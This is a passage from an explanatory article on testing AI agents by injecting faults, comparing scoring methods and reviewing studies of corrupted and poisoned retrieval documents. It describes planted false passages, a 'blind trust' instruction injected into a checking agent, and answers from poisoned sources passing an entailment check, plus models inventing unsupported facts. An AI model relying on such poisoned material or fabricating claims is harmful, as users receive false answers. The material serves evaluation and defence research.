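The AgentChaos developers measured how many more tasks agents failed under these faults. Truncated replies caused the largest increase, and automated diagnosis correctly identified truncation as the fault only 4.3% of the time. Garbled text raised the failure rate by less than seven percentage points, consistent with the ChaosLLM experiment, in which agents coped well with grossly garbled replies. How the agent systems ranked for robustness depended partly on the model. A system with a fixed sequence of planning, coding and debugging had the largest increase in failures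 with all four models, but a system of debating agents had the second largest with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smallest with GPT-5.2. These results come from a table on the project's home page, AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, and contradict the claim on the same page that the ranking is the same for all four models.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 fault types in teams of agents and injects them in three ways: it can edit the instructions that agents receive, rewrite an agent's output before it reaches another agent or a tool, or redirect and duplicate messages. Simple code injects faults such as deleted memory, malformed tool calls and repeated messages. Faults that change meaning need a second language model, which might replace a fact with a plausible falsehood or turn "likely" into a certainty. A model's falsehoods can be more convincing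 than random word swaps, but its changes are less predictable, so the experimenter has to check what it changed.

One MAS-FIRE fault, "blind trust", tells an agent to accept everything another agent sends it. Jia and colleagues gave this instruction to the checking agent in a system that answers questions about tables, and then put errors into the material it had to check. With GPT-5, which followed the instruction, the system still solved 6.3% of the tasks it had solved before. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, it solved 70.6%, because the checking agent often ignored the instruction. This fault changes the agent's instructions, so it is a very different test from feeding an agent a false record.

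| Injector | What it changes | What it can simulate | What it cannot directly simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCheck | One tool response, or a tool's description | Outdated, contradictory or empty data; timeouts; hostile content | Several faults at once; a fault that lasts over many calls |
| MCP-Injector | Tool responses throughout a run | Temporary and permanent failures; crude wrong values | A carefully chosen false value; faults between agents |
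| AgentChaos | The model's replies | Model outages; truncated, empty or garbled replies | A false record from a tool |
| MAS-FIRE | Instructions, agents' outputs and message delivery | Lost memory; falsehoods passed between agents; message floods | A false record from a tool |

The design of the agent system also limits which faults researchers can inject. Jia and colleagues could inject message-delivery faults into only one of their three systems, because the other two had no separate component for passing messages.

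Some newer tools inject faults at several points in the same system. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) does so at tool calls, model calls, guardrails (checks meant to block unsafe behaviour) and exchanges between agents. The experimenters paired faulted runs with fault-free runs on the same input, and removed every label that identified the fault before testing whether diagnostic methods could find it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that instead marks each fault in the run's record at the step where it occurred, so a developer can trace its effects through later steps.

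## Comparing the clean and the faulted score

After a faulted run, a grader can check the agent's answer against either the delivered context, which the injector has changed or cut, or the authoritative source as it stood before the injection. The choice can affect the score, because an answer can get full marks against one text and lose marks against the other. In a clean run the choice doesn't matter, because both texts hold the same facts.

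For an answer that makes *n* claims, the scores are

delivered-context score = claims that the delivered context supports ÷ *n*

source score = claims that the authoritative source supports ÷ *n*

The drop is the clean run's score minus the faulted run's score on the same task, and each score has its own:

delivered-context drop = delivered-context score (clean) − delivered-context score (faulted)

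source drop = source score (clean) − source score (faulted)

For the delivered-context drop, the grader compares each answer with what the agent read in that run, so the reference text changes with the fault. This drop measures whether the agent followed its material less closely when that material was damaged. For the source drop, the grader compares both answers with the original record. This drop measures how far the fault moved the answer from the facts.

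Neither score penalises an answer for leaving things out. For that the experimenter needs coverage:

coverage = required facts that the answer states correctly ÷ all required facts

The required facts come from the authoritative source, and the experimenter should list them before the runs begin. Otherwise the experimenter may be tempted to dismiss a fact as unimportant after an agent has missed it.

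### Four answers about one refund

In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's agent for the terms of a refund. The record holds four facts: the customer paid €80, has 30 days to return the item, will get the money back on the original card, and must pay the return postage. In the clean run, the agent reads the whole record and repeats all four facts, so it scores 4/4 against both texts and 4/4 for coverage. A fault could change the run in several ways.

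(A) The injector changes the return window from 30 days to 90, and the agent repeats the 90. The delivered context supports all four claims in the agent's answer, but the source supports only three. A customer who relies on the answer and sends the item back after two months will not get a refund.

(B) The tool result breaks off after the first two facts. The agent then guesses correctly that the money goes back to the card, and incorrectly that the shop pays the postage. The delivered context supports two of the agent's four claims, and the source supports three.

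(C) The result breaks off at the same point, but the agent gives only the two facts it received and adds that the record is incomplete. It scores 2/2 against both texts, with coverage of 2/4. (This treats the remark about the incomplete record as no claim at all. A judge that counted it as an unsupported claim, as Ragas did with similar remarks in Mohammadi's test, would give 2/3.)

(D) The injector changes the limit to 90 days, but the agent answers 30 because the model learned the shop's published terms in training. The delivered context supports three of the answer's four claims, and the source supports all four.

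| Run | Delivered-context score | Drop | Source score | Drop | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4/4 | – | 4/4 | – | 4/4 |
| A: repeats the false limit | 4/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.25 | 3/4 |
| B: guesses the missing facts | 2/4 | 0.50 | 3/4 | 0.25 | 3/4 |
| C: reports the gap | 2/2 | 0 | 2/2 | 0 | 2/4 |
| D: gives the true limit from memory | 3/4 | 0.25 | 4/4 | 0 | 4/4 |

On the delivered-context score, agent A, which passed on a false deadline, ties with agent C, which admitted a gap, and both beat the agent that gave the right deadline. So the score can stay flat when an answer is false and fall when an agent corrects an error. On the source score, A ties with B, although A repeated what it had read and B made something up. A and B also tie on coverage, which ranks C last even though it was honest. No single measure separates all four answers. The delivered-context and source scores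 together do, but they are the same for C as for the clean run, and only coverage tells those two apart.

### How often the four cases occur

Real models repeat false data about as faithfully as true data. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) took local Czech and Slovak facts and made false versions by swapping names, places and dates for others of the same kind. Nine models turned both versions into sentences, and a judge rated the sentences' faithfulness to the data from 1 to 5. The average was 4.49 for the true data and 4.44 for the false. The models' task was to put the data into words, so they were supposed to repeat false dates. But a support agent that treats its tool results the same way will produce case A, and its delivered-context score will hardly change.

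The experiment also produced a few examples of case D. In one, Llama 4 Scout correctly dated the Battle of White Mountain to 1620, although the date in the data it had to write up was 2013.

Whether case D is good behaviour is debatable. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), one of the works that score faithfulness and correctness separately, describes reciting a known fact instead of a retrieved one as "the failure a retrieval system exists to prevent". There is good reason for this view. If the shop really does extend its limit to 90 days, the agent that answers from memory still gives 30 and scores 3/4 against both texts. It was right in case D only because the experimenter had made the record wrong, and its answer doesn't show whether it noticed the conflict. An agent that answers "30 days, although your record has 90" is more useful in both situations, because the customer or the shop can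 check. None of the three measures gives it credit for that, so someone has to read the answers.

In B and C the agent received the same text. One sentence in the instructions may determine whether an agent guesses or admits that it doesn't know. When Mohammadi gave models reference material without telling them how to use it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the question parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. When he added a sentence telling them to answer only from the material and to say where it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts it could have answered. An experimenter who truncates a record is therefore testing the instructions as well as the model, and should keep the instructions identical in the clean and faulted runs.

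*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models by asking each question twice, once with a text that contained the answer and once with nearly the same text minus the key information. On average, 34 of the 39 models answered without the information more often than they refused with it. Switching on step-by-step reasoning raised the share of questions that Qwen3.6-27B answered when it should have declined from 28% to 57%. Olmo 3 7B guessed least, in 12% of cases, but it also refused 48% of the questions whose answers were in the text. Some guesses were correct, which Zhang and colleagues call leakage because the answers came from the model's own knowledge.

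They also explain that the question has to stay the same for both versions of a text. Earlier tests mostly used one set of questions for complete texts and another for incomplete ones, so a difference in results could come from the questions. Scoring each text separately can also give a middling score to a model that always answers, since answering is correct whenever the text contains the information. The same model scores zero when texts are scored in pairs, because it has to answer the complete version and decline the incomplete one to get credit.

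### Two verdicts for every claim

A grader can avoid much of the confusion between the four cases by recording both verdicts for each claim before adding anything up. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a tool for systems that retrieve documents before answering, does this. It checks every claim against the retrieved passages and against a reference answer, and names most of the combinations of verdicts. The claims from the refund example fit into its scheme as follows.

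| | The claim is correct | The claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The delivered context supports it | Ordinary use of the context: "you paid €80" | Noise sensitivity: the 90-day limit in A |
| The delivered context doesn't support it | Self-knowledge: the card in B, the 30-day limit in D | Hallucination: free postage in B |

Noise sensitivity here corresponds to adoption, where the agent treats a false value as true. Ru and colleagues built their scheme to diagnose ordinary retrieval, without injected faults, and they judge correctness against a complete written answer. In a fault-injection test, the original record is a better standard because a short reference answer may leave out true details that the agent correctly mentions.

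The table also explains how the two scores relate. Let *r* be the number of claims that only the delivered context supports, such as a repeated falsehood, and *m* the number that only the source supports, such as a lucky guess. Then

delivered-context score − source score = (*r* − *m*) ÷ *n*.

In case A the difference is (1 − 0)/4, or +0.25, and in case D it is (0 − 1)/4, or −0.25. A positive difference therefore means that the agent repeated something false, but the agent may also have done so when the difference is zero, because *r* and *m* can cancel. Suppose the record arrives with a 90-day limit and without the line about postage. The agent repeats the 90 days and correctly guesses that the customer pays the postage. Both scores are 3/4, and the false deadline goes unnoticed unless someone checks each claim. Averaging over many tasks makes this more likely, so a report should give *r*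 and *m* as separate totals.

### Coverage has to stand on its own

A cautious agent can get a high faithfulness score by saying very little. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) uses the term "faithfulness masking" for the extreme case, in which a model that refuses every question scores 100% on a metric that only counts made-up content.

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured how much this matters in practice. He used Formula 1 timing data, from which a program can list every fact that an explanation of, say, a pit stop should contain. Tests on open-ended questions usually lack such a list. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest share of supported claims of six leading models, 0.89, but stated only 0.46 of the required facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.82 of its claims supported and stated 0.84 of the facts. Most people would probably prefer Claude's explanations. In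 English, however, Grok stated 0.84 of the facts and had the best combined result of the six, though a content filter had removed 71 questions from its test.

When Santillana asked five models to state every fact the data supported, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. So low coverage after a fault doesn't necessarily mean the agent noticed the fault, and the clean run's coverage has to be recorded for comparison.

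Santillana combines the two figures into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, here the share of claims that are supported, with recall, here coverage. It works well for comparing models on intact data but poorly for comparing faulted runs. With the source score as precision, the agent that guessed (B) has a precision and recall of 0.75, so its F1 is 0.75. The agent that passed on the false deadline (A) also has an F1 of 0.75. The agent that reported the gap (C) has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. F1 therefore ranks the only agent that told the customer about the problem below the two that misinformed them. After a truncation, an agent that doesn't guess can't reach full coverage unless it can fetch the rest of the record.

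What counts as required also depends on the question. If the customer had asked about just the deadline, only one fact would be required, and the agent in case C would have covered it.

### How large a drop has to be

Every task has a clean run and a faulted run, so the experimenter can work out a drop for each task and then average the drops. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for comparing two models on the same questions, and they apply equally to one agent under two conditions. Let *d* be the average drop, *s* the standard deviation of the drops (how widely they spread around their average) and *N* the number of tasks. The 95% interval is

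*d* ± 1.96 × *s* ÷ √*N*.

With 50 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.30, the margin is 1.96 × 0.30 ÷ 7.07, or about 0.08. An average drop of 0.12 then has an interval from 0.04 to 0.20, which is reasonable evidence that the fault lowered the score. A drop of 0.05 has an interval from −0.03 to 0.13, which is compatible with no effect. *What Is Noise Sensitivity (RAG Eval)?*, from FutureAGI, a company that sells evaluation software, recommends blocking a release when distracting documents lower the score by more than 5 points. At this standard deviation, a team would need about 140 tasks just to reduce the margin to 5 points.

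Because pairing controls for the difficulty of the tasks, it also narrows the interval. Miller writes this as

variance of the drops = variance of the clean scores + variance of the faulted scores − 2 × covariance,

where the covariance is large if the same tasks score high in both conditions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the benefit for two models that each solve about half of 164 programming problems. If the analyst ignores the pairing, the models have to differ by 11 percentage points before the difference is statistically significant. With pairing, 8 points are enough, and with pairing and repeated runs, 2 to 4.

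Repeated runs matter because Kraishan found that even fault-free runs differ from one another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents in 12 combinations of model, surrounding software and settings, ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The share of solved tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of the ten runs. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and lowering it to zero did not remove the variation. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text. A faithfulness score might vary more or less than these pass rates, so an experimenter has to measure its variation for the agent being tested.

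An experimenter can measure ordinary variation by running the clean tasks at least twice and comparing the clean runs with each other. The average difference should be close to zero, and the spread of the differences shows how much of the 0.30 is ordinary variation. Suppose the differences between two clean runs have a standard deviation of 0.25, and faulted runs vary about as much as clean ones. Variances add, so ordinary variation accounts for 0.0625 of the total variance of 0.09. With four clean and four faulted runs of each task, that 0.0625 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and the margin for 50 tasks falls from 0.08 to about 0.06. If the standard deviation between two clean runs is instead only 0.05, nearly all the spread comes from the fault affecting some tasks more than others. Repeating runs then barely reduces the margin, so the experimenter needs more tasks.

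The clean and faulted runs should also take place close together in time. In Mohammadi's early trials at temperature zero, nine out of ten runs of one case gave the same answer, but six days later all three new runs gave the opposite answer. A team that compares today's faulted runs with last month's clean ones could mistake a change in the model service for the effect of the fault.

The 1.96 formula assumes the tasks are independent. Ten faults in the same refund record are not ten independent tasks, since an agent that knows the shop's terms might catch all of them. Miller recommends treating such groups as clusters. On one reading test with many questions per passage, allowing for the clusters made the margin three times as wide.

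It also assumes a fairly large number of tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using such intervals with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96.) In their simulations with 100 right-or-wrong questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and the share was lower with fewer questions. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the data, had the same problem. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad assumption about the possible values and update it with the results. For 50 tasks, the plus or minus 0.08 is best read as a slight underestimate of the uncertainty.

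The average drop can also be misleading. If 45 of 50 tasks are unaffected and the other five fall from 1 to 0, the average drop is 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. The average is the same if every task loses about a tenth of its score. An agent that gets slightly worse at everything needs different repairs from one that fails completely on one task in ten, so reports should give the number of tasks whose scores dropped alongside the average.

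Intervals of this kind don't cover errors by the judge. In the experiment with Czech and Slovak facts, Kochelka and colleagues had a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rate the same sentences. Its ratings dropped by 0.18 for false data, while those of the main judge, Kimi K3, dropped by 0.05. With thousands of sentences, either drop would be statistically significant. The researchers trust Kimi more because its ratings agreed better with human ratings, but Kimi was biased too. It rated sentences from true data 0.35 points higher than people did and sentences from false data only 0.16 points higher. The difference of 0.19 is nearly four times the drop in Kimi's ratings, so that drop may come entirely from the judge. A judge that treats true and false content differently will produce a drop in every fault-injection test, however well the agent does. The obvious safeguard is to have people grade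 a sample of both clean and faulted answers, because grades for clean answers alone won't reveal the problem.

A clean condition can also check the measure of adoption. For example, *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) includes runs with no corrupted passages and reports no adoption in them.

### One wrong argument, with and without

A larger experiment shows how much depends on the reference. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Bhaskar Gurram gave agents tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. A program replaced one argument (an input to the tool) in the agent's first tool call before the call ran. The new value was wrong but schema-valid, meaning it had the type and format the tool expected. For instance, the program changed London to Manchester, moved a date by 180 days, or replaced one patient's number with another's. The tool then returned the correct result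 for the altered input. The agent couldn't prevent the swap, but it could notice that the result didn't match its request and make the call again.

Gurram paired each of these runs with a clean run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs from seven models. He graded the runs with a program instead of a judge. The simulated tools always return the same result for the same input (except the calendar, which needed separate treatment), so the program could work out what the correct call would have returned. It checked whether the agent had made the right calls with the right arguments, whether any changes it made were correct, and whether the correct results supported the values in its answer. Values from the corrupted call did not count as support, so an agent that faithfully reports Manchester's temperature fails. This score is related to the source score, but it is strict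 and all-or-nothing.

The error rate rose from 52.4% in the clean runs to 74.5% in the faulted runs, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). Of the 1,085 pairs, the agent was right only without the fault in 286 and right only with it in 47. The difference of 239 pairs accounts for the 22.0-point increase. A wrong city should not help the agent, so the 47 are probably ordinary variation between runs, and some of the 286 must be too. Gurram ran each condition only once per task. Elsewhere in the study, two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero got different grades on about 15% of tasks.

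In many faulted runs, the corrupted call never took effect because the agent made no valid call. Gurram therefore analyzed separately the 376 pairs in which the faulted run made at least one call and none was rejected as invalid. In these pairs, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, an increase of 44.7 points (38.4 to 51.0). This is a closer estimate of the harm done by a wrong argument that gets through, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Gurram selected the pairs by what happened in the faulted run, so their agents and tasks may differ from those in the other pairs.

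A small drop from a low clean score is weak evidence of robustness, which is one more reason to report the clean score beside the drop. The error rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash rose by 0.6 points and that of GPT-4o-mini by 2.9, compared with 24.6 to 36.0 for the other five models. But Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 faulted runs, and its error rate was about 95% with or without the fault. It usually wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and Gurram's software accepted the answer without running the call. GPT-4o-mini executed no call in 95 of its 175 runs and often got the format wrong when it tried.

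Of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, 157 failed because the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In 135 of these, the answer also contained values that the correct result didn't support. The grading program doesn't record whether the agent copied those values from the corrupted result or invented them. A delivered-context score for the same answers would have distinguished the two. The other 22 failed on the arguments, but their answers passed the check on values, so a score based on answers alone might have accepted them. Another 39 of the 286 ended in refusals. The program counts these as errors, which is fair if the score is meant to measure whether the customer got the right answer, but an agent that declines to report a result it distrusts does much less harm than one that passes it on.

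Gurram then graded the same pairs with two common methods. When a panel of three language models judged the answers by vote, measured errors rose by only 2.5 points under the fault, with an interval from −0.2 to 5.6. With a simple text-matching rule, they *fell* by 3.2 points. The stored references described the tasks, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but didn't contain the correct values, so a judge couldn't use them to tell a right temperature from a wrong one. The panel marked about two thirds of the answers wrong in both conditions, which left little room for a difference. The matching rule accepted an answer about the wrong city because it shared words with the reference. Human graders with the same references did no better at spotting wrong values. Their majority disagreed with the program in 18 cases. When Gurram compared these with the correct tool results, the program was right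 in 16, the people in none, and two were unclear.

The sizes of these effects are specific to the study's setup. The tools were simulated, most of the models are now old, and the agents weren't shown which arguments each tool takes, so they made many invalid calls. When Gurram showed GPT-4o-mini the arguments, its accuracy on clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The gap between 22.0 and 2.5 points depends less on that setup, because both figures come from the same agents, tasks and answers. Earlier versions of the study relied on the panel of judges and reported a 3.4-point increase across a somewhat larger set of models.

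## What corrupted documents do to answers

Gurram's tools gave correct results for the wrong requests. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) measured how much accuracy language models lose in a different case, when the request is right but the document returned is wrong.

They started from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They turned each of its 14,042 test questions into a short reference article that gives the correct option, and had Claude 3 Haiku, a small older model, write 12 damaged versions of every article. There are four kinds of damage, each in a subtle, a moderate and an obvious form:

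- Factual corruption replaces the correct option with a wrong one.
- Contradiction keeps the correct option but adds a statement that a different one is correct.
- A numeric typo drops, adds or swaps a digit in the correct answer but leaves its letter (A to D) alone.
- Relevance poisoning adds two or three off-topic sentences.

Five models answered the same 700 questions under 15 conditions, giving 52,500 answers in total. The conditions were: no articles, clean articles only, each form of damage separately, and all versions mixed together. All the articles were in one collection, and a filter controlled which versions the search program could return, so the search did not change between conditions. The prompt contained no warning that articles might be wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the damaged conditions averaged over the three severities.

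| Articles available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Off-topic sentences | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
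| All versions mixed | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Factual corruption and contradiction lowered the models' scores by 10 to 71 percentage points compared with clean articles. Numeric typos lowered them by at most 10 points, and off-topic sentences by less than 5.

### Why the clean scores looked alike

With clean articles, all five models scored between 98.6% and 100%, although their scores without articles ranged from 42.3% to 86.7%. Each clean article contains a sentence giving the letter of the correct answer, and an asterisk marks the same option in a list below. A model only has to find the letter and copy it, which even a small model does almost perfectly. The clean condition therefore can't test what a model does when copying is a mistake. Qwen scores slightly higher than Opus on clean articles but 45 points lower under factual corruption. The scores without articles don't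 predict this reversal either, since Qwen leads Opus there too.

The same design explains why off-topic sentences did so little harm, since the correct letter was still in the article. One passage of the paper describes this damage as replacing the content with filler, but the appendix describes adding sentences to it, and the results fit the appendix. Llama scored 94.0% with these articles and 42.3% with none, so it must have been getting the answers from them. This shows that models can ignore some extra text, but not that they cope when a search returns nothing useful. Numeric typos also left the letter in place, so they are only a mild test of how a wrong number would affect a written answer.

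### Worse than having no documents

Under factual corruption, all five models scored lower than they had without any articles. Without an article, a model answers from what it learned in training. With one, it tends to go by the article, even when it could have answered correctly by itself. Qwen fell from 83.1% to 29.9%, so it must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one on at least 53 of every 100 questions, or 64% of those it could answer unaided. The same calculation for Opus gives a minimum of only 5%. (The paper also remarks that accuracy can fall below random guessing. That rests on one result, Llama's 23.1% with moderate contradictions, and the interval around it includes 25%.)

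Four of the models scored lower with contradictory articles than with no articles, but Opus scored 10.6 points higher. The articles still contained the correct answer alongside the false one, and Opus apparently picked the correct one most of the time.

Moderate contradictions did more harm than obvious ones. Sonnet answered 55.7% of questions correctly with subtle contradictions, 41.1% with moderate ones and 56.1% with obvious ones. Accuracy dipped in the same way for DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, by 7 to 15 points, while Opus barely changed. Yang and colleagues are cautious about the three smaller dips, but the confidence intervals in their table don't overlap, so the dips are unlikely to be due to chance.

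The cause of the dip is less clear. Severity meant how assertively the added statement contradicted the article. A subtle statement is hedged, so a model may give it little weight. An obvious one is so blunt that the model may detect the contradiction. A moderate one could pass for an ordinary correction. That would explain the pattern, but nobody has tested it. Claude 3 Haiku wrote the statements to specified severity levels and no person checked those levels, so the moderate statements may have been more persuasive for some other reason.

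When the search could return every version, about 79% of the retrieved articles were damaged, yet the models scored between 74.7% and 95.0%. Half of the damaged versions (those with typos or off-topic sentences) still give the right letter. Yang and colleagues rightly warn against treating the score on this mixture as a worst case.

Their percentages are better for comparing models and kinds of damage than for predicting error rates in a real product. Real documents rarely state the answer to the user's exact question along with its multiple-choice letter. One model produced all the damage, and two of the five models tested come from the same company as that model. MMLU questions were probably in the models' training data, which raises their scores when they answer without articles. The newest of the five models dates from February 2026. Each model got one set of articles and gave one answer,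 so the experiment doesn't cover agents that can search again.

### What happens to a faithfulness score

RAGStress measures accuracy, not faithfulness. A model that copies the wrong letter from a corrupted document is repeating its context, as the refund agent did with the 90-day limit, so its delivered-context score would probably have stayed high even in the condition where Qwen's accuracy fell by 70 points. Yang and colleagues didn't compute that score, and their scoring doesn't separate the planted answer from other wrong answers. *In RAG We Trust?* makes that distinction for 1,911 generated answers.

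Few studies report a claim-level score with both clean and poisoned documents. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) come closest in *MIRAGE*. They had a model make small factual changes to web passages and then asked for long answers. Their score combines the share of claims that a verifier found supported with a measure of whether the answer made enough claims. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.9% without any passages, 53.9% when half of the passages were polluted and 39.9% when all were. These figures behave like source scores, because the verifier can't have been checking claims against the polluted passages. If it had, answers copied from those passages would have scored well and answers from memory badly.

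The remedy tested was to compare claims across passages, drop those that conflicted, and ignore all the passages if too little consistent material was left. This brought the score with fully polluted passages back to 78.0%, mostly because the model returned to answering from memory.

*Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) reports a similar drop with text and images. A judge compared each whole answer with clean evidence, regardless of what the model had read. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o-mini's average support was 0.908 with clean text and 0.490 with polluted text.

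Both experiments confirm that the source score falls. Evidence about the delivered-context score is harder to find, but a thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), comes close. Planting false passages in a collection of official UK building guidance reduced accuracy on the questions the system answered from 89.6% to 68.0%. In some configurations, an entailment model checked each answer against its cited passages and withheld answers it couldn't confirm.

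When nothing filtered the passages beforehand, 115 wrong answers passed this check, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. The checker gave these a higher average confidence than correct answers (0.74 compared with 0.64), which makes sense because the planted passages did support the wrong answers. Among answers that cited no planted passage, correct ones usually got higher confidence, so the checker was a fairly good guide to correctness only when the sources were intact. It held back most answers, right or wrong, and these figures describe only the ones it let through.

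Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, likewise found that an entailment check on its own caught none of 15 poisoned cases in their main test. (Some of the poisoned documents may never have reached the model, so the check had less to catch than 15 suggests.)

But corrupted documents can also produce low scores. *Confundo* (2026) describes poisoned documents designed to make models ramble off topic, and an automatic detector flagged at least 95% of the resulting answers as hallucinated, up from 6% or less. The delivered-context score can stay high when the damage gives the model something false to repeat, but it falls when the damage stops the model from using the documents properly.

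### Passages that disagree

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tried to isolate the harm by considering only questions a model could already answer. She gave two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, 100 questions, many of them about common misconceptions. Each came with three passages, of which none, one, two or all three were false. GPT-4o had answered 74 of the questions correctly without passages. Of those 74, it got 28 wrong when all three passages came from Wikipedia, 31 when one passage was false, 34 when two were false and 42 when all three were false.

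The 28 errors with supposedly clean passages are surprising, but a search program had picked the passages, and some may not have contained the answer. On Yigit-Sert's scale of how assertive an answer sounded, from 0 to 2, GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with Wikipedia passages, so the Wikipedia errors averaged 0.4 at most. Many of the 28 were presumably hedged replies that failed to give the fact, whereas most of the 42 with false passages asserted something untrue. The rise from 28 to 42 therefore understates how much worse the answers became for someone relying on them.

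### Agents that can search again

A search agent can respond to a bad document by looking for another one. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested whether this helps. They replaced the search tool with a language model that wrote one new document for every search. One scenario had no faults. In each of the other six, about half or all of the documents had one type of fault: they were untrustworthy (from a disreputable-looking site), irrelevant or false. Twelve agent systems each attempted 400 questions in all seven scenarios, for a total of 33,600 runs. Each run ended in one of five ways: a correct answer, a wrong answer, an admission that the agent didn't know, no properly formatted answer, or the agent reaching its limit of 100 tool calls.

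Several agents did not take a document's source into account. Search-R1, a small agent trained to search, answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly whether the sites looked reputable or like fake news. The documents themselves were accurate, so ignoring the warning signs did not lower its accuracy here, but it would have relied on false documents just as much.

Irrelevant documents did far more harm than the off-topic sentences in RAGStress. In DeepStress, Search-R1's rate of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2% when every document was irrelevant. These documents no longer contained the answer, whereas the articles in RAGStress did. False documents misled some agents even more. SpiqaDR, another small search agent, answered that it didn't know in 38.0% of runs with irrelevant documents, but in only 15.2% with false ones. A false document on the right subject is harder to recognize than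 an irrelevant one because it looks like what the agent was searching for.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models more often stopped short of giving a wrong answer. The ones set to think briefly tended to admit that they didn't know, while the ones set to think at length kept searching until they reached the limit. Rousseau and colleagues wanted to give credit for such caution when the evidence was bad, so they scored each run as

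1 for a correct answer; 1 − *ρ* for an admission or for reaching the limit; 0 for anything else,

where *ρ* is the share of trustworthy documents times the share of relevant ones times the share of factual ones. If all the documents are sound, *ρ* is 1 and giving up earns nothing. If all of them are false, *ρ* is 0 and giving up earns as much as a correct answer.

The faithfulness score separates agents with similar accuracy. With fully degraded documents, GPT-5-nano on its medium setting answered 41% of questions correctly and Search-R1 35%, but their scores were 0.84 and 0.37. However, the score gives too much credit to agents that never stop. GPT-5-mini on its highest setting scored 0.96 with only 27% correct answers, and much of that credit came from runs that hit the limit without giving the user an answer. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that the two outcomes aren't equivalent and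 also report them separately. Their setup is also simpler than a real search, which returns several documents at once and lets an agent compare them.

### Should a model follow a false document?

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as correct when it repeats a false text, which RAGStress counts as a failure. It uses about 1,000 school science questions, each with several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, written by a language model. The prompt tells the tested model to use only the information in the text. For example, one question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The text describes the magnetic properties of wood, and the answer counted as correct is "Wood is magnetic".

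GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the 2024 test, answered 96.3% of these questions correctly from memory but gave the text's answer only 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues treat this as a serious gap in faithfulness. RAGStress would count an answer of "buoyant" as a success because it in effect scores answers against the authoritative source, whereas FaithEval scores them against the delivered context.

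There is a good case for FaithEval's rule. As in the refund example, a document that contradicts the model's training data may be newer rather than wrong, and the model often has no way to distinguish the two. If the agent follows its documents, the developer can at least trace a wrong answer to a wrong document and have it corrected. Invented facts are also useful for testing because they can't be in the model's training data.

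One argument for RAGStress's rule is that a wrong answer can harm the person who acts on it, such as a patient given the wrong dose, even when the error came from a document. Most of the models could answer most of the exam questions unaided, so they had the knowledge to notice the errors. Following the text also makes least sense on the questions FaithEval chose, because the facts are well known and haven't changed. Training a model to do well on them would teach it to repeat false claims to users, such as telling a pupil that wood floats because it is magnetic.

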